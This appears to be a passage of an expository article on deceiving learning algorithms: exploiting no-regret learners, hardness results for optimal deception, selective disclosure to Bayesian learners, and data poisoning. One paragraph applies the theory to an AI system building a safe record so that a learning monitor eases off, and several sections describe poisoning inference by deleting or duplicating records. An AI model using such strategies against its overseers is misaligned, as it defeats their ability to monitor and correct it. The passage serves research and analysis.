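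Let U* be the highest average payoff any path achieves. Deng and colleagues prove that a plan fixed in advance can earn arbitrarily close to U* per round against every mean-based learner, and that no such plan can guarantee more against all of them. U* is therefore the exposure that all mean-based learners share, but a deceiver who knows a particular learner's exact rule may earn more. In the guessing game, for example, U* is zero, yet the deceiver wins half a point per round from follow-the-leader by exploiting ties that are too fine to appear in the path.

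Deng and colleagues left open whether any algorithm could always find the best path. Later results show that planning almost optimally against mean-based learners is NP-hard.

### Selling to a buyer who learns

The idea of exploiting mean-based learners came from auctions. In *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) consider a seller who offers the same buyer one item each round. The buyer's value for the item changes randomly between rounds, and the buyer learns separately how to bid at each value. This is a plausible model of online advertising, where a company may be the only bidder for its own name. Braverman and colleagues cite evidence that most advertisers' bids on Bing were consistent with no-regret learning.

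In their example, the item is worth 1/4 to the buyer in half of the rounds, 1/2 in a quarter of them and 1 in the remaining quarter, for an average of 1/2. The best fixed price earns the seller 1/4 a round, or 300 over 1,200 rounds. Suppose she instead gives the item away for 600 rounds to a buyer who bids 1, then charges that buyer 1 in each of the other 600. The buyer can always bid 0 and pay nothing, but then does not get the item.

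| Value | Buyer's total from bidding 1, after 600 rounds | Average change per round after that | When it stops buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 75 | −0.375 | After round 800 |
| 1/2 | 75 | −0.125 | Never, as the total reaches zero only at the end |
| 1 | 150 | 0 | Never |

The buyer pays 1 whatever its value for 200 rounds, then pays 1 half of the time for the last 400. The seller earns 400 instead of 300. The free rounds work like Top in Deng and colleagues' game because they build up a total that takes a long time to wear away.

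The seller can offer more bids, each generous at first and overpriced later, and time these changes so that the buyer purchases in every round and ends with almost no net gain. Braverman and colleagues prove that she can then collect any fraction below 1 of the item's average value, minus a loss that becomes negligible in long games. In the example, she would collect nearly 600 points over 1,200 rounds, if that is long enough for the loss to be negligible. The same schedule works for every distribution of values, so she doesn't need to know what the buyer is willing to pay.

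The seller can't take more than the full value of the items. Her revenue is that value minus whatever the buyer keeps, and as *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (2023) explains, a no-regret buyer can't lose an amount proportional to T, because a buyer can always earn zero by bidding nothing.

The schedule works only because the buyer considers bidding far more than the item is worth to it. A buyer that never bids above its value is safer, but the seller can still exploit it by selling the item for 1/2 throughout, while refusing bids of 1/4 for the first 400 rounds and accepting them afterwards. When the item is worth 1, the buyer keeps bidding 1/2, because the seller starts accepting the lower bid so late that its total payoff catches up only at the end. This second schedule earns the seller 350 points.

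The best approach against a buyer of this kind is to demand a minimum bid that falls over time. Its revenue depends on the distribution of the buyer's values. Braverman and colleagues describe a family of distributions with highest value H in which a fixed price earns 1 per round, the falling minimum earns on the order of ln ln H, and the full value is ln H. For large H, the falling minimum can therefore beat a fixed price by any factor and still leave most of the value uncollected.

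A buyer that doesn't know the schedule can't tell whether a run of high prices is permanent or temporary, and its good early results are real evidence in favour of bidding high, so it can't simply stop overpaying. It can, however, use what it has learned at lower values. In the original example, the buyer keeps buying when its value is 1/2, even after learning to stop when its value is 1/4. Braverman and colleagues build a no-regret rule that also compares the buyer's results at each value with how it would have done by behaving as it does at lower values. Against that rule, no schedule earns noticeably more than the best fixed price.

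## When finding the best deception is computationally hard

The dynamic program over counts slows down as the deceiver gets more actions, and no other method can stay fast in every game unless P = NP. Computer scientists prove such claims by *reduction*, which means taking a problem known to be NP-hard and building a game whose best deceptive sequence reveals the solution. Any method that found this sequence quickly would then solve the original problem quickly too.

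### A logic puzzle inside a game

Ahmadi and colleagues start from *3-SAT*, a problem about logical formulas. A formula has variables, each either true or false, and clauses, each listing three conditions of which at least one must hold. The question is whether any choice of truth values satisfies every clause. Take three variables, x, y and z, and two clauses:

- C1: x is true, or y is true, or z is true.
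- C2: x is false, or y is false, or z is false.

In the game built from this formula, the deceiver has two actions for each variable, one that sets it to true and one that sets it to false, plus an action called Done. The learner has one action for each variable, one for each clause, and its own Done action. The game is zero-sum, and the table gives the learner's payoffs.

| | X | Y | Z | C1 | C2 | Done |
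|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **x true** | 0 | −2 | −2 | −4 | 0 | −1 |
| **x false** | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 | −4 | −1 |
| **y true** | −2 | 0 | −2 | −4 | 0 | −1 |
| **y false** | −2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −4 | −1 |
| **z true** | −2 | −2 | 0 | −4 | 0 | −1 |
| **z false** | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −1 |
| **Done** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −L |

The game lasts four rounds, enough to set each variable once and then play Done. The deceiver wins the large prize L only if both players play Done in the same round. A follow-the-leader learner plays Done only when Done has the highest running total.

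Done loses 1 point for every variable she sets, so it is at −3 after three rounds. A variable's column loses 2 points whenever she sets a different variable. After three rounds, it is at −4 if she has set each variable once, but at −2 or higher if she has set that column's variable more than once. A clause's column loses 4 points each time she meets one of its conditions, so it is at −4 or lower if she has satisfied the clause and at 0 if she hasn't. Done therefore leads after three rounds only if she has set every variable once and satisfied every clause.

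The next table follows her best plan, with ties going to the leftmost column.

| Round | X | Y | Z | C1 | C2 | Done | Learner | Deceiver | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | X | y true | 2 |
| 2 | −2 | 0 | −2 | −4 | 0 | −1 | Y | x true | 2 |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | −4 | −8 | 0 | −2 | C2 | z false | 4 |
| 4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −8 | −4 | −3 | Done | Done | L |

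If she sets z to true in round 3, C2 stays at 0, so the learner plays C2 in the last round and she earns nothing by playing Done. Playing Done a round early doesn't work either. After "y true" and "x false", for example, X, Y and Done are tied at −2, and the learner breaks the tie by playing X. She can't try again, because playing Done subtracts L from the Done column's total even if the learner was playing something else.

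Her best plan earns L + 8. Without the prize, she can earn at most 4 a round, or 16 in total. She would be limited to 16 if the formula contained all eight possible clauses on three variables, since every choice of truth values violates one of them.

Now set L to 1,000 and suppose a fast planner always earned at least 2 per cent of the best possible total. For the formula with two clauses, the planner would have to earn at least 2 per cent of 1,008, or just over 20, which it could reach only by winning the prize L. Running the planner and checking whether its sequence wins L would then show whether a formula has a solution. The same construction works for n variables, with n + 1 rounds and adjusted payoffs. Because L can be as large as necessary, no fast planner can guarantee any fixed share of the best total, however small, unless P = NP.

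### Errors that grow with the horizon

A second version of the proof is about how many points a planner loses. Ahmadi and colleagues put c copies of the game along the diagonal of one large payoff table and fill the rest with zeros. Each copy has its own prize, and only moves within a copy affect that copy's totals. The deceiver has c(n + 1) rounds, exactly enough to win all c prizes if the formula has a solution.

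After scaling the payoffs so that each prize is worth 1, she can earn at least c if the formula has a solution and less than 1 if it doesn't. For instance, with 99 variables (n = 99) and 100 copies (c = 100), the game has 10,000 rounds and 100 prizes, so the difference is about √T. More copies bring the difference closer to T. By the theorem, getting within T^α of the best total is NP-hard for any α between 0 and 1, even in zero-sum games. The construction can't produce a difference proportional to T, because each prize takes n + 1 rounds to win and n has to grow for the puzzle to be hard.

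These results are about the deceiver's total payoff, but they apply equally to computing the deception bonus exactly. The Stackelberg value is quick to compute, and adding it to the bonus gives the total.

The prize, L, is much larger than the other payoffs in the game. In the proof, L exceeds T(2n − 2). In the example with 99 variables, that bound is almost two million, while the other payoffs are whole numbers no larger than 196. In July 2026, Ahmadi and colleagues left open whether the problem is still hard in zero-sum games whose payoffs are all integers bounded by o(T), that is, growing more slowly than the number of rounds. Many ordinary games fit that description. Small integer payoffs help a planner when the learner has few actions, but the number of combinations of totals still grows exponentially with the number of actions.

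### How the results developed

The first hardness results left a fast planner plenty of room, and later ones removed much of it.

| Source | Learner | Games | What no fast planner can guarantee unless P = NP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assos and colleagues, 2024 | Follow-the-leader | General-sum | Losing less than 1 point over the whole game |
| Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, 2025 | Multiplicative weights | General-sum | Losing less than a certain fixed amount per round |
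| Ahmadi and colleagues, July 2026 | Follow-the-leader | Zero-sum | Any fixed share of the best total, or a loss below T^α |
| Overman, August 2026 | Replicator dynamics | Rank-one | Estimating the best total to within 0.1 |
| Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, October 2026 | Mean-based learners | General-sum | Losing less than a certain fixed amount per round, even with mixed strategies |

Assos and colleagues based their proof on the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether a network has a round trip that visits every point exactly once. In their game, the deceiver can earn T points if such a trip exists and at most T − 1 if it doesn't. This rules out a planner that gets within any chosen percentage of the best total in time polynomial in the game's size and in the accuracy demanded. A fast planner that always falls exactly 1 point short of the best total remains possible, and would satisfy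 almost any deceiver. They also left open whether no-regret learners such as multiplicative weights are easier to plan against.

In *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman closed both gaps for multiplicative weights. As Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis describe the result, the planner's loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T, even when the learner updates slowly and the number of actions is only a small power of T.

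Overman asked whether planning becomes easy again in *rank-one games*, the nearly zero-sum family that includes his game of training and harvesting. Finding a Nash equilibrium is easy in these games, so there was reason to hope. His reduction starts from the clique problem. A *clique* is a group of points in a network that all link to one another, and finding the size of the largest is NP-hard. The deceiver has one action per point, and the learner has four per link. Their payoffs make her total almost exactly

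$$\frac{n^2}{3}\left(1-\frac{1}{\omega}\right),$$

where n is the number of points and ω is the size of the largest clique. She gets this total by dividing her time evenly among the points of that clique. Each linked pair contributes twice the product of the shares of time she gives to its two points. A triangle therefore gives 2 × 3 × (1/3)² = 2/3, compared with 2 × (1/2)² = 1/2 for a single link.

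In this game, a constant mixture of actions does about as well as any plan that changes over time. The computational difficulty comes entirely from choosing which actions to mix, so a deceiver who kept the mixture constant would still face it.

The result is less informative about large losses. When Overman rescales the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, he has to lengthen the game to match. For a network of 10 points and 20 links, the game lasts about 8 billion units of time, and the error that the theorem rules out is still only 0.1 over the whole game. The paper is also a recent preprint. Overman developed the main reduction with ChatGPT and takes responsibility for verifying the proof.

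### A loss in every round

Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis extended the linear loss from multiplicative weights to mean-based learners in general, provided the gap at which the learner abandons an action is small enough compared with T. Even a planner that knows the exact learner and can use a mixed strategy in every round can't reliably do nearly as well as the best sequence of pure actions.

The hardness proof starts from *independent sets*, which are groups of points in a network with no links between them. The network's N points are divided into groups of r, and all the points in a group are linked to one another, so an independent set can contain at most one point from each group. Dinur and Safra had earlier proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish networks where some independent set has a point in every group from networks where no independent set has points in more than 1/128 of the groups.

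In the game, the deceiver can play a set-up action, or she can activate or harvest any point v. The learner has a reward action for each point, an alarm for each point, an alarm for each link, and a neutral action that always pays 0. She earns 1 when she harvests v while the learner plays v's reward action, and nothing otherwise. Let P be the number of set-up rounds so far, and let A_v and H_v be the number of times she has activated and harvested v. The learner's running totals are:

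$$\begin{aligned}
\text{reward action for } v:&\quad A_v-H_v-\tfrac{P}{N}\\
\text{alarm for } v:&\quad A_v-\tfrac{3P}{2N}\\
\text{alarm for the link } uv:&\quad A_u+A_v-\tfrac{3P}{2N}
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose three points form a chain, 1–2–3, and the learner uses follow-the-leader. The deceiver begins with 300 set-up rounds, which put every reward action at −100 and every alarm at −150. She activates point 1 for 150 rounds, raising its reward action to 50 and its alarm to 0. She then harvests it for 50 rounds, earning 1 per round, until its reward action is back at 0. Point 3 has no link to point 1, so she can do the same there and earn another 50.

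If she tries point 2 after point 1, the alarm for their link rises to 150 + 150 − 150 = 150. The reward action for point 2 reaches only 50, so the learner plays the alarm and she collects nothing. To collect from many points, she has to choose an independent set.

She can push an alarm back down with more set-up rounds, but these also push down the reward actions, and it takes N of them to lower a reward action by 1 point. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis handle this by dividing the game into stretches during which P grows by at most half. They prove that the points from which she can collect a noticeable amount within one stretch always form an independent set. If the largest independent set has k points, her total is at most about 6kT/N. She can also earn about kT/(6N) by using an independent set of k points. The two bounds differ by a factor of 36, which is smaller than the factor of 128 between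 the two kinds of network, so a good enough plan is always sufficient to tell which kind the network is.

Mixed strategies don't help because the argument depends only on how much the deceiver has played each action in total. If she spreads her probability over many points, the counts become fractions and the same inequalities hold.

The loss that the theorem rules out is 1/(24r) per round. The proof doesn't give a value for r, but if it were 256, the loss would be about 1 point in 6,000 rounds. That is small partly because there is little to win in these games. With r = 256, even the best plan earns at most about 0.023 a round. The loss is large relative to what is available, since the same two bounds imply that no fast planner can guarantee more than about 28 per cent of the best total in every such game.

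### Why zero-sum games are both hard and easy

Ahmadi and colleagues prove that the best deception in a zero-sum game is computationally hard even to approximate. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that playing best replies in these games yields a payoff that falls short of the best plan's by at most the learner's regret. The two results are compatible because the second guarantee weakens as the learner's regret grows.

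In the game with three variables and a prize of 1,000, a follow-the-leader learner loses 1,008 points to the deceiver's best plan. The learner would have lost only 4 by playing X throughout, so its regret is 1,004. The guarantee is therefore only that best replies earn at least 4 points. If the deceiver breaks ties in favour of the action listed first, best replies earn 10, because in round 3 she sets x a second time instead of setting z.

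In a long game against a no-regret learner, by contrast, the regret per round is small. Finding the best sequence may still be hard, but a deceiver who settles for best replies does nearly as well.

In long zero-sum games, low regret protects a learner even if the best deception is easy to compute. This protection is weaker in short games with large prizes, because the bound on regret grows with the size of the payoffs. Over four rounds with a prize of 1,000, the bound gives almost no protection. In general-sum games, low regret doesn't limit the deceiver's total payoff in this way, so the hardness results for multiplicative weights matter there.

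### Does hardness protect the learner?

Unless P = NP, no program can quickly find a near-optimal plan for every payoff table against any of the learners in the table of results, even if its designer tailors it to that learner. A plan that narrowly misses can also be nearly worthless, as when best replies earn 10 points instead of 1,008.

But these theorems are about the worst games, which researchers built to be hard. The constructions depend on exact payoffs. In the logic game, for example, Done wins by a single point. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis leave open how much random noise can be added to the payoffs before their result fails. Their construction allows 900 rounds for the chain of three points, so noise of up to 0.05 per payoff could shift a total by as much as 45 points there, and harvesting relies on a lead of 50.

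The hard games also have many actions. The deceiver has seven actions in the four-round logic game and 19,900 in the 10,000-round version with 100 copies, more actions than rounds in both cases. The independent-set games need far fewer actions than rounds, but the number of actions still has to grow with the horizon. If the number of actions is fixed, the dynamic program over counts is still fast. Very small games don't need the dynamic program. The logic game with three variables has only 7⁴ = 2,401 action sequences, so a computer can quickly try them all.

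Some real deceivers have thousands of actions, such as a seller who can charge any price. Overman suggests counting the independent differences between the learner's running totals that the deceiver can steer, which may be a better measure of difficulty than the number of actions. A learner with two actions has only one such difference, but in Overman's hard games the number grows with the network. Nobody has yet shown that planning is easy in general when this number is small, and Overman leaves the question open even for rank-one games in which the learner has three actions.

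The most serious objection is that a deceiver doesn't need the best plan. She can find simple plans without a search, such as playing Top and then Bottom, or giving items away and later overcharging for them. NP-hardness doesn't determine how often such plans make a good profit, and these examples suggest that they can be very profitable.

A deceiver who designs the game can avoid the search. She could choose the truth values first and then write only clauses that they satisfy. She would then know the winning sequence, while anyone else would have to solve the formula to find it.

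Hardness is a bigger obstacle for the defender, who needs an upper limit on the deceiver's gain from any sequence. Simulating the learner for T rounds is enough to confirm that one sequence is profitable, but no quick way to verify such a limit is known. Overman applies this point to AI systems whose overseers learn from their behaviour, such as a monitor that intervenes less as a system builds up a safe record. An auditor who searches a large game and finds no profitable deception has therefore learned little about the worst case, unless the search also proves an upper limit on the gain from any deception it missed.

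## Misleading a Bayesian learner by choosing what it sees

A Bayesian learner gives a probability to every hypothesis it considers possible, and revises those probabilities as evidence arrives. If θ is a hypothesis and D is the data, Bayes' rule is

$$P(\theta\mid D)=\frac{P(D\mid\theta)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}P(D\mid\theta')\,P(\theta')}.$$

The *prior*, P(θ), is what the learner believed before it saw the data, and the *posterior*, P(θ|D), is what it believes afterwards. The posterior then becomes the prior for the next piece of evidence. Bayes' rule is therefore an update rule whose state is the learner's belief, and a deceiver who knows the prior and the probabilities P(D|θ) can predict every change in that belief.

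A deceiver can badly mislead a Bayesian learner just by choosing which true observations the learner sees. Even if the learner makes no arithmetical mistakes, it can reach the wrong conclusion because it treats those observations as if nobody had chosen them.

### Hiding coin flips

A learner wants to estimate the probability that a coin lands heads, and initially considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. After seeing h heads and t tails, its estimate (the average of its posterior) is

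$$\frac{h+1}{h+t+2}.$$

The full record has 10 heads and 10 tails, which would give an estimate of 11/22, or 0.5. The deceiver may hide six flips. She hides six tails, which raises the estimate to 11/16, or 0.6875. The learner also becomes 94 per cent sure that the coin favours heads, rather than 50 per cent.

She could hide any of about a million subsets of the 20 flips, or any of 60,460 within her budget of six. But the learner's estimate depends only on how many heads and tails it sees, so she needs to consider at most 121 pairs of counts, of which 28 are within her budget. For this goal she doesn't need to search at all, because hiding a tail always raises the estimate and hiding a head always lowers it.

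A longer record protects the learner only if the number of tosses the deceiver can hide doesn't grow with it. With 100 heads and 100 tails, hiding six tails moves the estimated probability of heads only to 0.515. If the deceiver can hide 30 per cent of the record, the estimate reaches 0.71, and the learner is more confident in it than it would be with a shorter record.

### What the learner leaves out

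Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, trace this kind of error to the difference between learning that something is true and being shown it. Their best-known example is the Monty Hall puzzle. A car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors, and goats are behind the other two. A contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, then opens door 3 and reveals a goat. Taken at face value, this observation leaves the car equally likely to be behind door 1 or door 2.

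However, if the car is behind door 2, the host had to open door 3, because he never opens the contestant's door or reveals the car. If the car is behind door 1, he could have opened either door 2 or door 3, and he opens door 3 with some probability q. The probability that the car is behind door 1 is then q/(1 + q). This is 1/3 if he chooses at random, and zero if he opens door 2 whenever he can. A contestant who merely rules out door 3, and so gives each remaining door a probability of 1/2, is right only if q is 1.

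A learner can take an observation at face value if it was equally likely to appear in every situation consistent with it. Statisticians call this condition *coarsening at random*. Grünwald and Halpern show that it rarely holds. No host can satisfy it for both doors he might open, because he would have to be certain to open each one when the car is behind door 1, and he can open only one. The coin record also fails the condition, since the deceiver hides flips because they are tails.

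### From teaching to deception

A good teacher also chooses what a learner sees. Zhu, in *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (2013), looked for the examples D that best teach a target θ* to a learner whose prior the teacher knows. The teacher minimizes

$$-\log P(\theta^*\mid D)+\text{effort}(D).$$

The first term is small when the learner believes strongly in the target, and the second might charge a fixed cost for each example.

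Searching all possible sets of examples is infeasible in general. But for *exponential-family* models, which include coin flips and the normal distribution, a learner with a matching type of prior has a posterior that depends only on the number of examples and a few totals computed from them. Zhu therefore finds the best totals first, then looks for examples that add up to them. If the effort term is convex and fractional values are allowed, the first step is a convex problem, which is easy to solve. The second step ranges from trivial to difficult, depending on the model.

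Suppose the learner is estimating the mean of a normal distribution with known variance σ², and its prior for that mean is normal with mean μ₀ and variance σ₀². To teach the mean μ* with n examples, the teacher should make them add up to

$$s=n\mu^*+\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_0^2}(\mu^*-\mu_0).$$

If μ₀ is 0, μ* is 1, both variances are 1 and there are four examples, the examples should sum to 5, so the teacher can show 1.25 four times. Showing the true mean four times would leave the learner at 0.8, so the examples have to overshoot it to offset the prior.

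The same thing happens in Zhu's example with three possible outcomes. The target probabilities are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, but the learner's prior strongly favours the first outcome. With a penalty of 0.3 per example, the best teaching set contains the three outcomes 0, 2 and 8 times. A set of the same size that matched the target exactly, with counts of 1, 3 and 6, would teach the learner less well. A learner with a very narrow prior may not be worth teaching.

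The same calculation works when the target θ* is false, in which case it finds the best way to deceive the learner. Zhu notes that the teacher may be an adversary. Four identical measurements are suspicious when the variance is supposed to be 1, but the learner doesn't detect even this crude fabrication because it treats the variance as known and never checks it.

A deceiver who can only hide real observations has less freedom in the second step than one who can invent them. Inventing two heads and a tail gives an estimate of exactly 0.6. With the record of 20 flips and a budget of six, a deceiver who can only hide flips gets closest by hiding four tails, which gives 0.611. If the observations are arbitrary numbers, choosing which to hide so that the rest have an exact total is the *subset-sum* problem, which is NP-hard. Pushing the estimated mean as high as possible is still easy, because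 the deceiver just hides the smallest numbers.

### Selecting from real data

Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, extended selection to models in which no short list of totals is enough. Their attacker gives each record a whole-number weight w_i: 0 deletes it, 1 leaves it alone and 2 duplicates it. The learner's posterior becomes

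$$P_w(\theta)\propto P(\theta)\prod_i P(x_i\mid\theta)^{w_i}.$$

The attacker chooses a full target posterior, which lets her change one conclusion while leaving the others roughly as they were. She looks for record weights that bring the learner's posterior close to this target with at most B changes. Each record contributes a separate factor, so the problem would be convex if she could use fractional weights. Carreau and colleagues either solve that version and round the result, or change one whole record at a time.

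Carreau and colleagues tested the second approach on a microcredit trial of 16,560 Mexican businesses. The full data gave an average effect on profit of −4.71, with a range of plausible values that just included zero. After 20 changes to the data, the estimate was 6.28 and the range lay just above zero. If about half the businesses were in each group, one group's total profit would have to change by roughly 90,000 to move its average by 11, or about 4,500 for each altered record. The attack must therefore have relied on a few businesses with extreme results. In simulated data, too, they found that the records useful to the attacker were those with the most influence on the fitted line, which suggests that noisy data are easier to exploit.

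These attacks mixed deletion with duplication, so they don't show how far deletion alone would have moved the estimate. A learner could discard duplicates, but real datasets often contain genuine ones.

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) simulates a propagandist who misleads policy makers by choosing which results to show them. Scientists repeatedly test a new treatment that works slightly more often than the old one, which succeeds 50 per cent of the time. The policy makers start out sceptical of the new treatment. They update by Bayes' rule on results, none of them falsified, from some of the scientists and from the propagandist, who passes on only results that favour the old treatment. In many of the simulations, the scientists all became more than 99 per cent sure that the new treatment was better, while the policy makers became nearly certain of the opposite.

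Most of the misleading results that the propagandist can share come from small studies. If the new treatment works 55 per cent of the time, about 26 per cent of studies with ten trials will have fewer than five successes. A policy maker who thinks the success rate is either 55 or 45 per cent, and gives the higher rate a probability of 25 per cent, will lower that probability to below 1 per cent after seeing nine such studies with four successes each. With 1,000 trials per study, fewer than one study in 1,000 would have more failures than successes. When each policy maker still listened to the same number of scientists, adding more scientists often made policy makers easier to mislead, because the propagandist had more misleading results to choose from. The model favours the propagandist in one respect, because policy makers can receive the same result from her and from a scientist and count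 it twice.

### Half-truths in a network

In these examples each observation bears on the answer separately. *Deception through Half-Truths* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2019) studies the case where observations can interact. The learner predicts a set of future yes-or-no variables from a set of present ones, and each future variable depends on some of the present ones, called its *parents*. The deceiver sees all the present values and may hide up to k of them. The learner assumes a hidden value is missing by accident and uses the variable's prior probability instead.

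Half-truths of this kind can produce beliefs as wrong as any lie could. The proof works like inspecting a machine that has 1,000 parts and fails if any part is faulty. Each part is faulty with probability 0.0069, so before looking, the learner expects about seven faults and is 99.9 per cent sure that the machine will fail. Suppose seven parts are faulty and the deceiver hides the reports on those seven. The learner sees 993 sound parts, assumes that the other seven are probably sound too, and becomes 95 per cent sure that the machine will work. In larger machines with a suitable fault rate, this false confidence approaches certainty.

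The deceiver's choice is obvious here but extremely hard in general, as Estornell and colleagues prove using logical formulas. The formula from the logic game, for example, is true when at least one of x, y and z is true and at least one is false. Suppose all three are true, which makes the formula false, and the learner has to predict whether the formula is true. The learner's prior probability that any given variable is true is only 1/64, so if the deceiver hides a variable, the learner will think that variable is probably false.

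If the deceiver hides nothing, the learner knows that the formula is false. If she hides z, the learner is 98 per cent sure that it is true. If she hides all three variables, they all look false, and the learner thinks the formula has only about a 5 per cent chance of being true. A good choice of what to hide therefore gives a solution to the formula, in which the visible variables are true and the hidden ones are false.

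With n variables, the proof lowers the prior probability to 1/2^{2n}. A mask that matches a solution then makes the learner almost certain, while any other mask gives a probability of at most 1/2^n. A fast algorithm that always came within a factor of n, or even n¹⁰⁰, of the best mask could therefore determine whether any large enough formula has a solution, and its existence would imply that P = NP.

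The problem becomes easier when the variables combine in simpler ways.

| What a future variable's probability depends on | What a fast algorithm can guarantee |
|---|---|
| Any function of its parents | No polynomial factor of the best result, unless P = NP |
| The number of parents that are "yes", always rising or always falling with it | At least 1/n of the best result |
| A weighted sum of its parents | The best result, if the deceiver's score adds up the errors |

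The middle row could describe voters whose opinions depend on how many of their friends like a candidate. Hiding one friend's view may achieve nothing until the deceiver hides another's as well. Choosing which k views to hide then resembles picking the k people in a network with the most friendships among them, and researchers don't expect any fast method to come arbitrarily close to the best answer. In the last row, hiding each value changes the deceiver's score by a fixed amount, so she ranks the values by that amount and hides the top k.

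For the middle row, Estornell and colleagues' algorithm takes each future variable in turn, finds which values to hide to distort it most, and keeps the best of the resulting masks. With 50 variables, it guarantees only 2 per cent of the best result. They combined it with a greedy method that repeatedly hides whichever value helps most at that step, and which has no guarantee. On random networks, the greedy method accounted for most of the combination's performance. On networks designed to make the greedy method fail, it did poorly but the combination did not. These results are better for the deceiver than the theorem suggests, though the networks were artificial.

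### Finding persuasive facts

In a similar study, *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, Wojtowicz (2024) asked whether a persuader with a collection of true facts can raise someone's belief in a claim to at least p by choosing which facts to present.

Suppose a claim could be true in three ways, each with a weight of 3. Three rival explanations have a weight of 9 each, and one further possibility has a weight of 1. Each of three facts rules out a different pair of rivals, but also one of the three ways the claim could be true.

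| Facts reported | Weight left for the claim | Weight left for everything else | Belief in the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 28 | 24% |
| Any one | 6 | 10 | 38% |
| Any two | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| All three | 0 | 1 | 0% |

The full evidence proves the claim false, yet any two of the facts make it look likely. In larger problems, the persuader has to rule out every rival claim with as few facts as possible. This is the *set cover* problem, which is NP-hard, so finding persuasive facts is NP-hard as well. Wojtowicz reaches the same conclusion from a related puzzle, but his printed proof is flawed because reporting every fact is always the best choice in the problem it constructs. Using set cover instead proves the result without this flaw.

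Checking a persuasive case takes only arithmetic. Anyone who hears two of the facts can confirm that they support a belief of 75 per cent. Wojtowicz suggests that this asymmetry between finding a case and checking it explains why people accept arguments they could not have found themselves, even when all the facts are public, and why law and other persuasive trades need so much skilled labour. But someone who checks only the facts presented can't tell whether a third fact would have overturned the case.

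Wojtowicz also proposes the theorem as a basis for predicting how AI will affect these trades, since people and machines face the same search. He does not work out or test a prediction, and the theorem alone doesn't determine one. If the only method were to try every selection of facts, a machine a thousand times faster could handle just ten more facts in the same time. Good shortcuts could help far more, and NP-hardness doesn't rule them out for ordinary cases. A persuader hardly needs a machine when the facts are independent measurements and the claim is about their average, because cherry-picking is easy in that case, as Wojtowicz points out.

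### Learners that ask what is missing

A learner that knows someone has selected the evidence can draw conclusions from what is missing. In the inspection, the learner should expect seven of the 1,000 reports to be missing if a deceiver is hiding every fault.

Suppose the learner knows that there were 20 coin flips and that the deceiver wants a high estimate of the chance of heads. A deceiver with 20 heads would show them all, so if any flip is missing, the learner infers at least one tail. A deceiver with exactly one tail therefore gains nothing by hiding it. The same reasoning applies to two tails, then three, and so on, until the learner counts every missing flip as a tail and the deceiver gains nothing by hiding any of them. Gao (2022), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, credits this result to Grossman and Milgrom and shows why it fails when the learner doesn't know how much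 data the deceiver has.

Suppose the learner sees a record of 10 heads and 4 tails. Before seeing it, the learner thought the sender was equally likely to be an honest person showing a complete record of 14 flips or a deceiver showing a record of 20 flips with six tails removed. Bayes' rule then gives odds of 7 to 5 in favour of honesty, and the learner estimates the probability of heads as 0.61. This is too high if the deceiver sent the record and too low if the honest person did.

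Gao analyses very large datasets and finds that senders with plenty of unfavourable data discard some of it so that the rest looks favourable. If a good coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time and a bad one 50 per cent, someone with 100 flips of the bad coin can keep all 50 heads and about 21 tails, which looks just like 71 flips of the good coin. Discarding flips shrinks the dataset, so if nobody could have had more than 100 flips, a record of 80 with 70 per cent heads must come from the good coin. Senders with a lot of bad data gain from the learner's uncertainty, while those with good data or little data lose.

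Suspicion can also backfire when the learner is wrong about the deceiver's aim, because a deceiver who knows the suspicious update rule can plan against it. Suppose the learner counts every missing flip as a tail, but the deceiver wants a low estimate. If she hides six heads from the original record, the learner arrives at 5/22, or 0.23, instead of the 0.31 it would have reached by taking the evidence at face value.

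Grünwald and Halpern add that a learner often can't say how likely each possible disclosure was, and that listing all the possibilities may be impractical. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) proposes alternative rules for cases where modelling the selection is a problem and taking the disclosure at face value gives the wrong answer.

### When the learner knows the policy

Economists often assume that the learner knows exactly how the other side chooses what to reveal. In *Bayesian persuasion*, a model Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced in 2011, a sender designs a source of information, and a receiver who knows the design acts on what the source reveals.

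Suppose one product in five is good, and a buyer buys only products that are at least 50 per cent likely to be good. With no information, the buyer never buys. With a perfect test, the seller sells 20 per cent of the time. She can do better by publicly choosing a test that passes every good product and a quarter of the bad ones. Then 40 per cent of products pass, and half of those are good, so the buyer is just willing to buy them.

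The seller has doubled her sales without giving the buyer a false belief. A product that passes really is 50 per cent likely to be good, and one that fails is certainly bad. Averaged over all products, the buyer's belief is 0.4 × 50 per cent, or 20 per cent, which is the true share of good products.

A Bayesian learner can be misled on average if it takes selected evidence at face value. Suppose the deceiver hides up to six tails from every record of 20 coin flips, whatever the coin's bias. Averaged over all the coins the learner considers possible, its estimate of the probability of heads is 0.63, while the true average is 0.5. If the learner knew the deceiver's policy and the length of the full record, its estimates would also average 0.5.

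The seller's 40 per cent is a Stackelberg value, because she announces her policy and the buyer best-responds to it. She gains from deception only if the buyer is wrong about the policy. If the buyer believed that only good products could pass, the seller could pass and sell every product, and the extra 60 percentage points would come from deception.

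## Falsifying training data and rewards

A deceiver who can only hide true observations is limited by what the record contains. If the record has 10 heads and 10 tails, hiding six tails raises a Bayesian learner's estimate of the chance of heads to 0.69. Relabeling six tails as heads raises it to 0.77, and the record keeps its full length, so the learner can't notice anything missing. Falsifying data in this way is poisoning, and researchers who study it usually call the deceiver the attacker.

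### A training problem inside an attack problem

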